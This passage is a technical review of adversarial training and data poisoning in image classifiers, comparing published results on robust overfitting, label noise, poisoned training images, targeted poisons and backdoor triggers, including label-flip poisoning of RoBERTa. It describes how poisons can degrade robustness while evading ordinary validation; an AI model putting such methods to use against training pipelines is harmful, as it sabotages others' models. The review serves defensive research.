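The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* states that adversarial training makes networks robust to label noise. The results of Zhu and colleagues support this for standard accuracy, but do not show that a network trained on noisy labels is as robust to perturbations as one trained on clean labels.

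### Robust overfitting

Late in adversarial training, adversarial test error can start to rise while adversarial training error is still falling. This is called robust overfitting, and standard accuracy can keep improving while it happens. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) reports that Rice, Wong and Kolter tested several common ways to reduce overfitting in 2020, including penalties on large weights and training on blends of two images. None worked better than stopping early, at a point chosen with a validation set.

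Dong and colleagues measured the effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and tested with AutoAttack, both at an epsilon of 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% at the end of training, while standard accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. Boundary error therefore grew from 35.3 to 43.5 points, although the longer training would have seemed helpful if only standard accuracy had been measured.

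These networks used the original CIFAR-10 labels. If only about half a percent of those labels are wrong, mislabelled images probably don't explain the whole six-point fall in robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues proposed that adversarial training itself creates label noise.

### Label noise from perturbed images

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. Suppose perturbing a clear picture of a cat makes it slightly ambiguous, so that "cat" is now right with a probability of 90%. If every perturbed image like this keeps the label "cat", Dong and colleagues count 10% of the labels as noise.

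This is a milder error than labelling a cat "dog". "Cat" is still the best single label for all these images, and the harm comes from training the network to be certain of it. So the usual requirement that the correct label stay the same within the perturbation budget does not exclude this kind of noise.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the noise. With probability at least 1 − delta, its share in the perturbed training set is at least

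(epsilon/2)·(1 − q)·(s/L) − (epsilon²/4)·S − √( log(2/delta)/(2N) ).

Here q is the average true probability of the given label on unaltered images, and L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes. The constants s and S are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the perturbation budget, and N is the number of images. The theorem assumes that the original labels contain no errors and that the adversary takes one gradient step against the true label probabilities.

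The bound is most informative for ambiguous images. If everyone would agree on the label of each original image, q is 1, the first term vanishes and the bound is below zero. The theorem also requires the probability of the given label to curve upwards in every direction, which is unlikely for a clear image, where that probability is already near its maximum.

A second theorem replaces the true probabilities with those of an adversarially trained network, but subtracts an extra error term that grows with the number of balls needed to cover the training images. If the balls have radius epsilon and each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images needs its own, the subtracted term is about 8.6 at a delta of 0.05. A share of labels cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information in that case. Larger balls reduce this term but increase another error term.

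Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training. With epsilon at 16/255, test error rose late in training. It did not rise when they used the unaltered images, or when they added Gaussian noise instead, even at a size of 80/255. Large perturbations alone are therefore not enough to cause the overfitting.

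The experiments did not test whether the perturbed images were ambiguous. An adversarial perturbation can change the patterns a network relies on without changing what people see, and this might also cause overfitting.

Dong and colleagues also found that robust overfitting was milder with smaller perturbation budgets, and when they trained on the images that a group of networks classified most confidently. Both results agree with the theorem, since a small epsilon or a high q lowers the bound. But choosing confidently classified images removes many rare images as well as mislabelled ones, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of difficult image causes the overfitting.

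The adversarial test error of a large network fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, and a small network's error fell throughout. The second fall, known as epoch-wise double descent, often requires many wrong labels in ordinary training. Its appearance in adversarial training is consistent with hidden label noise but is only indirect evidence of it.

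If copied labels are too certain, less certain labels should help. Dong and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then used its predicted probabilities on perturbed images as labels for a second network. They adjusted the certainty of these probabilities and mixed them with the original label, choosing the certainty and mixing proportion to minimise the loss on perturbed validation images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

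| Dataset | Original labels, best | Original labels, final | Adjusted labels, best | Adjusted labels, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The adjusted labels almost eliminated robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 they raised final robust accuracy by 7.4 points, but early stopping with the original labels would have raised it by 5.9. Standard accuracy was also about 1.8 points higher than with early stopping. Softer labels also weaken the influence of ordinary labelling mistakes, so the improvement does not prove that the perturbations caused the noise. These results are from 2021 and a small network, and the best current CIFAR-10 models are far more robust.

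### A loss function for both kinds of corruption

Jana and Ghosh (2026) proposed *rSDNet* to protect a network against both wrong labels and adversarial perturbations with a single loss function. rSDNet replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses that give less influence to examples whose given labels have low probability under the network.

Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's label. Apart from a constant factor, rSDNet multiplies the label's usual contribution to the gradient by p^B, where B depends on the settings beta and lambda. With beta at 0.1 and lambda at −0.5, both within the recommended range, B is 0.55. A label with a probability of 0.9 keeps about 94% of its usual influence, while one with a probability of 0.01 keeps only about 8%. A wrong label that the network has not yet fitted therefore has little effect, but so does the correct label of a rare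 image that the network still gets wrong.

Jana and Ghosh proved a limit on how much uniform label noise can raise the expected loss on clean data. With ten classes, the limit is finite for noise rates below 90%. It applies to ordinary inputs and does not bound adversarial error.

In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, rSDNet with suitable settings performed well at noise rates from 10% to 50%, while the accuracy of cross-entropy fell substantially. Some existing losses did as well or better on particular datasets. Without noise, the best rSDNet setting reached 67.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.82% for cross-entropy. Both figures come from a small convolutional network and are low by current standards.

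The evidence on adversarial perturbations is much weaker. Jana and Ghosh tested only on MNIST and made the adversarial images by attacking a separate network with one hidden layer. They trained their classifiers on these fixed images and tested them on others made in the same way, so they never attacked the classifiers themselves.

Even the cross-entropy baseline correctly classified between 97.8% and 99.5% of the FGSM and PGD test images, which used an epsilon of 0.3. But after training on the PGD images, it correctly classified only 65.2% of unaltered digits. It had probably learned to recognise the perturbations made for the other network, much as the FGSM-trained networks of 2017 learned to recognise one-step attacks. With different settings, rSDNet's best results after PGD training were 99.6% on perturbed images and 65.8% on unaltered ones. These small gains on fixed perturbations are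 not evidence of lower adversarial error.

Jana and Ghosh also tested label noise and perturbations separately. To support the claim that one remedy works for both, an experiment would have to train a network on noisy labels and then attack that same network directly, preferably with AutoAttack.

### Training against poisoned labels

Adversarial training can also use an adversary that changes labels instead of images. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a method that uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a weighted subset of the training examples. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of a few examples chosen at random from those with the largest weights, then takes a training step on the altered labels.

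Bal and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean the accuracy of a model trained on poisoned labels, measured on unaltered test inputs with correct labels. This is standard accuracy after poisoning, which differs from robust accuracy in the sense used for small perturbations. A model can score well on it and still fail when its inputs are slightly perturbed.

The comparison includes a network trained on inputs perturbed with PGD, so it also tests whether ordinary adversarial training resists deliberately chosen wrong labels. The data were 2,000 points in a plane, in two classes, and the attacker flipped the labels of points far from a linear classifier's boundary. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

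| Labels flipped | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | Support vector machine | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.6% | 87.1% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 64.7% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 76.8% |

PGD training helped by 4.5 points when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 6.6 points at 20%, but made almost no difference at 10% or 25%. It therefore doesn't reliably protect against wrong labels chosen by an attacker, even on data this simple. FLORAL did better at every level of poisoning, though it beat the PGD-trained network by only 1.2 points at 20%.

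The improvement was much smaller on film reviews. Bal and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels poisoned, RoBERTa's final accuracy was 77.2%. FLORAL applied to RoBERTa's internal representations reached 86.4%, but a plain support vector machine on the same representations reached 85.8%, so adversarial training on labels added only 0.6 percentage points.

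## Experiments with altered training images

A poisoner can also keep the correct labels and change the images slightly. This is harder to detect than flipping labels and can make a network trained on those images almost useless. Adversarial training prevents most of this damage when the changes are small. Other alterations make even an adversarially trained network much less robust, although in one case its standard accuracy improves. Most of these attacks do serious harm only if the poisoner alters every training image.

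### Features that predict the class but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) divides the patterns that predict an image's class into two kinds. A robust feature, which might be the shape of an animal's head, still predicts the correct class after any perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature, which may be a faint texture that people never notice, predicts the class in ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate a different class. Networks learn both kinds because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels.

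In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinarily trained network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels would look wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified many unaltered test images correctly. When the new classes were random, an image's visible content did not predict its label, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also predict the class in real images.

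Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained on different halves of MNIST often fail on the same adversarial examples. Shared non-robust features could also explain this result.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment that compared the two ways of labelling the perturbed images. Networks trained with the apparently wrong labels did almost as well on ordinary images as networks trained on clean data, but those trained with the correct labels failed. A perturbed picture of a dog labelled "dog" can therefore affect a network much as a picture of a cat labelled "dog" would.

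### Alterations that raise standard error

Fowl and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 so that a network trained on clean images misclassified it, but they left the correct labels in place. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classified only 6.25% of unaltered test images correctly after training on the altered images, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned to associate features with the wrong classes. It also failed to classify the original versions of its training images. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images reduced test accuracy only to 90.52%.

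On ImageNet, altering the training images did more damage when all images of a class were moved towards the same wrong class. Accuracy then fell from 66.56% to 1.45%, compared with 36.63% when each image could move towards any wrong class. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a network ignores added features that do not help it tell the classes apart. If every hen image contains ostrich features, those features reliably predict the label "hen", and the network learns them.

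The added pattern can be random rather than taken from real images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks, one of which added the same faint random pattern to every image of a class. A ResNet-18 given standard training on these images reached 10.12% test accuracy. Because the pattern predicted the training labels perfectly, the network relied on it and learned little about the objects. It then did poorly on test images, which lacked the pattern.

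Adversarial training almost completely prevented the loss of standard accuracy caused by the altered images. PGD training on images with the random patterns gave 84.57% standard accuracy, compared with 85.18% for PGD training on clean images. Across the six attacks, standard accuracy ranged from 9.40% to 61.35% under ordinary training and from 82.84% to 86.74% under PGD training. Both the alterations and the training adversary were limited to 8/255. Adding random noise during training helped very little.

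Tao and colleagues also proved why adversarial training helps. Suppose the poisoner moves each image by at most epsilon and leaves its label alone. The original image is then within epsilon of the altered one, so it is among the images that the training adversary could produce. The loss on the original cannot exceed the worst loss within that budget, and averaging over all images gives

standard risk on original images ≤ adversarial risk on altered images.

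Adversarial training reduces the right-hand side of the inequality, which limits the left-hand side. This guarantee requires a training budget at least as large as the poisoner's, and it is useful only if the network reaches a low adversarial loss on altered images in general, not just those in the training set. In practice, smaller budgets can be enough. Against changes with an l-2 length of up to 0.5, the best training budgets for five of the attacks were between about 0.1 and 0.4.

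The protection still has the usual cost in standard accuracy, here about nine points on clean images.

### Why robustness needs a larger training budget

The theorem limits standard error on unaltered test images, but an adversary can move a test image by a further epsilon. The perturbed image may then be as far as 2·epsilon from the altered training image, while training with a budget of epsilon only covers images within epsilon of it. A poisoner could therefore damage robustness without reducing standard accuracy.

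A model from Tao and colleagues shows how this happens. Like the example of Tsipras and colleagues, it has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the strong feature has mean y, and each of 30,000 weak features has mean 0.01·y. Each feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The poisoner and the test-time adversary may each change every feature by up to epsilon = 0.02. The poisoner can reverse the weak features, giving them a mean of −0.01·y, or reinforce them, giving them a mean of 0.03·y. The table gives the accuracies of the best linear classifier for each kind of training, calculated from these assumptions. All tests use unpoisoned data.

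| Training data | Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 97.7% | 15.6% |
| Original | Adversarial, budget 0.02 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Weak features reversed | Ordinary | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Weak features reversed | Adversarial, budget 0.02 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Weak features reinforced | Ordinary | 97.1% | 6.5% |
| Weak features reinforced | Adversarial, budget 0.02 | 97.7% | 15.3% |
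| Weak features reinforced | Adversarial, budget 0.04 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

An adversarially trained classifier ignores any feature whose mean the training adversary can cancel. With a training budget of 0.02, it ignores the original weak features, whose mean is 0.01, and relies on the strong one. Reinforcement raises the weak features' mean to 0.03 in the training data, which the adversary cannot cancel, so the classifier uses them. On real data their mean is still 0.01, and an adversary can reverse it. The poisoned classifier is 13.6 points more accurate than the robust one on ordinary inputs, but 68 points less accurate under attack. A training budget of 0.04 (2·epsilon) makes the classifier ignore the weak features again.

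*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports that this happens in neural networks too. It calls the reinforcing changes "hypocritical perturbations" because they appear to help the learner, and shows that they harm conventional adversarial training on benchmark datasets. It recommends enlarging the training budget to no more than 2·epsilon. Its analysis assumes the poisoner alters the whole training set.

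The 2021 experiments may have produced the same effect. When Tao and colleagues made the images easier for an ordinary network to classify, PGD training reached 86.74% standard accuracy, 1.6 points more than on clean images. Those results do not include robust accuracy, so it is unclear whether robustness fell.

### Alterations that raise adversarial error

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) measured this hidden damage most clearly, in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*. They tested robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues designed in 2022 to keep the training loss low even when adversarial training perturbs the images to raise it. The noise changed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255. When the perturbations in adversarial training and testing were also limited to 8/255, the noise raised standard accuracy from 81.45%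 to 83.68% but lowered robust accuracy from 50.47% to 37.92%.

Standard accuracy was slightly higher with the altered data, so checking only that measure would have missed the loss of robustness. The best robust accuracy at any epoch was 12.6 points lower than with clean data, and the difference between standard and robust accuracy grew from about 31 to 46 points. This difference only approximates the boundary error, because Zhang and colleagues recorded the best value of each accuracy during training and the two may come from different epochs.

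Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) found a much larger loss of robustness in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They altered all training images by up to 32/255, then trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and tested it with 20-step PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255 for both. One of their datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
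|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 85.14% | 51.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered | 56.52% | 0.57% |
| SVHN | Clean | 91.43% | 56.88% |
| SVHN | Altered | 63.88% | 0.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 57.52% | 27.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Altered | 46.72% | 11.52% |

This attack adds features of another class, B, to every image of class A. The features come from an adversarially trained network and are robust, so the perturbations in the victim model's own adversarial training cannot easily remove them. The victim learns that features of class B indicate class A, a rule that fails on unaltered images. The attack again depended on consistency, since adversarial training still worked well when Wang and colleagues chose the other class at random for each image.

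Ilyas and colleagues found that both robust and non-robust features are useful in ordinary training. Tao and colleagues report this correctly, but Wang and colleagues overstate it as the claim that ordinary training extracts only non-robust features.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial error rose by 51.1 points, of which 28.6 came from higher standard error and 22.5 from higher boundary error. A trainer with clean test images would therefore notice this harm much more easily than the harm from error-minimising noise. Without clean test images, training may look very successful, because robust accuracy on the altered training images exceeded 95%, compared with about 70% when the network trained on clean images.

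The size of the changes matters too. Older error-minimising noise, designed for ordinary training, reduced robust accuracy to 13.34% when Wang and colleagues also allowed it changes of up to 32/255. But the attack of Fowl and colleagues reduced it only to 47.89% at the same size, so large changes alone do not guarantee a large drop.

The near-zero robust accuracies come from the last training epoch. Zhang and colleagues warn that poisoned data can make adversarial training collapse late, which exaggerates the effect of the poison. They note that a trainer could avoid the collapse by stopping early. Stopping early requires validation images that the poisoner has not altered.

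Zhang and colleagues also tried small visible stickers, which covered 3% of each image but could change those pixels by any amount. A training adversary limited to 8/255 per pixel cannot remove a sticker. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 81.45% to 63.69% and robust accuracy from 50.47% to 38.39%. Because the gap between the two shrank, the extra mistakes on unperturbed images can account for the whole increase in adversarial error. The stickers and the error-minimising noise reduced robust accuracy by almost the same amount, but in quite different ways.

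Poisoning can also reduce the robustness that a certificate guarantees. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) targeted classifiers that take a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. For a chosen class, barely visible changes to training images reduced the average certified radius (the size of the largest perturbation that a certificate covers) by more than 30%. The certificates remained valid because they depend only on the finished classifier, which poisoning had made less robust.

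### Changing the answer for one image

A poisoner may want the network to mislabel only one test image. Zhang and colleagues altered 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255 and adversarially trained networks against perturbations of up to 2/255. The attack changed the predicted label of the chosen test image, which was itself unaltered, in 62.5% of runs with ResNet-18 but in none with VGG-11. Standard and robust accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary validation would not reveal the attack.

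Longer training made the poison more effective. In one set-up, it succeeded in none of the runs trained for 40 epochs, 62.5% of those trained for 60, and all of those trained for 80. The longer runs also showed robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues used a single poisoned dataset and eight runs for each training length, so the result shows that training length can matter, but not how often it does.

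### How realistic the attacks are

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. Where two error rates appear, the first is for training on clean images and the second for training on altered ones.

| Attack | Images altered | Largest change | Victim's training | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, features of wrong classes | 100% | 8/255 | Ordinary | 5.44% → 93.75% | Not reported |
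| Tao and colleagues, features of wrong classes | 100% | 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 14.82% → 15.82% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, error-minimising noise | 100% | 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 18.55% → 16.32% | 49.53% → 62.08% |
| Zhang and colleagues, stickers | 100% | Any change to 3% of pixels | PGD, 8/255 | 18.55% → 36.31% | 49.53% → 61.61% |
| Wang and colleagues, all images | 100% | 32/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 14.86% → 43.48% | 48.29% → 99.43% |
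| Wang and colleagues, most images | 80% | 32/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 14.86% → 19.43% | 48.29% → 62.08% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one target image | 4% | 16/255 | PGD, 2/255 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

The most damaging attack depends on altering every image. When Wang and colleagues left 20% of the CIFAR-10 images clean, robust accuracy was 37.92%, compared with 0.57% when every image was altered. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 35.15%, so adding the altered images helped slightly. Fowl and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on partly altered data did about as well as networks trained on only the clean images in that data.

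This makes the attacks a poor model of an outsider who slips a few images into a large dataset. They are more realistic when someone controls all the training images, such as a social media company that alters users' photographs before publishing them so that others can't train on them. Several of the papers propose this use. The protection is fragile because the photographs can't be changed again after publication, and a trainer may have older copies or later adopt a better defence.

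A poisoner may also control every image of one person, which is more plausible than altering a whole dataset. In a face-recognition experiment, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. The attack causes high standard error for a few classes rather than a general loss of robustness.

The targeted attack needs the smallest share of the training data, but that share is still 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images. They all come from one class of 5,000, so the poisoner must control 40% of that class. The victim model was also trained against perturbations of at most 2/255, only a quarter of the usual 8/255.

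The limit on pixel changes also affects how visible they are. A limit of 8/255 can keep changes hard to see, whereas 32/255 allows each pixel value to move by up to an eighth of the full range. Wang and colleagues show that the objects stay recognisable, so the labels remain correct, but a person inspecting the images might well notice the noise.

### Larger training budgets and clean data

When Wang and colleagues doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 and kept the test budget at 8/255, robust accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 data rose from 0.57% to 44.25%. The same training on clean images gave 52.54%. However, standard accuracy was only about 67% on either dataset, compared with 85.14% for clean images at the usual training budget.

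A guarantee would reduce accuracy even further, because the argument behind the 2·epsilon rule requires a training budget that covers both the poisoner's change and the test adversary's, which here total 40/255. Training with a budget of 32/255 already reduced standard accuracy on clean images to 34.50%. The trainer also has to guess how much the poisoner has changed the images, and no realistic l-infinity budget covers a sticker whose pixels can take any value.

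Adding clean images avoids this drawback. Tao and colleagues found that extra clean data improved both standard and robust accuracy on SVHN, and the results with 20% clean data are consistent with this. But the trainer needs a source of images known to be unpoisoned. Validating on such images can also help the trainer decide when to stop training.

### Training against poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to defend against altered training data that causes errors on particular test images. During training, their method alters some images in each batch so that learning from them would make the network misclassify other images in the batch. The network then trains on the whole batch with correct labels, which makes it less sensitive to such alterations.

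The method reduced the success rate of an attack called gradient matching from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. In another test, only the last layer of a network was retrained, and the poisoner altered 1% of the images by up to 16/255.

| Defence | Attack success | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
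| Training against poisons | 10% | 88.64% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% |

Training against poisons lost far less accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. Filtering did better still, but Geiping and colleagues had chosen a case that suits filters, since many poisoned images cluster around one target. They also gave the filters the number of poisoned images. Filters become much less useful when the poisoner alters a large part of the dataset.

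The defence was weaker against visible trigger patches. Its best version, which pasted in patches from other training images, reduced the success rate of a small logo trigger from about 80% to 26%. These experiments measure whether a poisoner can control particular answers, not whether the method prevents a general rise in adversarial error, so they offer no evidence that it protects against the attack by Wang and colleagues.

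### Safety against efficacy

A defence that makes a network less sensitive to its inputs may also make it worse at fitting legitimate data. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied this with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

minimise over theta: E[ L + (kappa/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖² ]

A larger kappa makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. Adversarial training has a similar effect, because for a small l-2 budget epsilon the worst-case loss is approximately L + epsilon·‖∇ₓL‖. Granziol analysed the penalty in kernel ridge regression, which can serve as a model of very wide networks, and proved that increasing kappa weakens the influence of poisoned examples. The model can then fit fewer independent patterns, however, and its training error rises.

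Experiments with deep networks showed the same trade-off. Granziol used backdoors with wrong labels, whereas the earlier attacks used correctly labelled images. The table gives results with 2% of the training data poisoned.

| Kappa | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
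| 10,000 | 450 | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor after 90 epochs, but training for 450 epochs restored most of it. Accuracy was then about 79% and backdoor success about 71%, almost the same as with the medium penalty and shorter training. Longer training improved the trade-off slightly elsewhere in the table. These figures do not support Granziol's description of the resulting networks as "immune to data poisoning". His conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without losing expressive power is also broader than the theorem, which concerns only this penalty.

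Robustness to small perturbations may conflict with robustness to backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to backdoors, and Tao and colleagues mention experiments with the same result. A likely reason is that a conspicuous trigger is a robust feature. Small perturbations cannot erase it, and adversarial training discourages the network from using many of the weaker features that would compete with it. Granziol's penalty is closely related to adversarial training but had the opposite effect on backdoors, so the conflict probably depends on the kind of trigger and the strength of the defence. Adversarial training does help when the poison consists of changes small enough to fall within its perturbation budget, as in the experiments of Tao and colleagues, but those results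 don't imply that it protects against a visible trigger.
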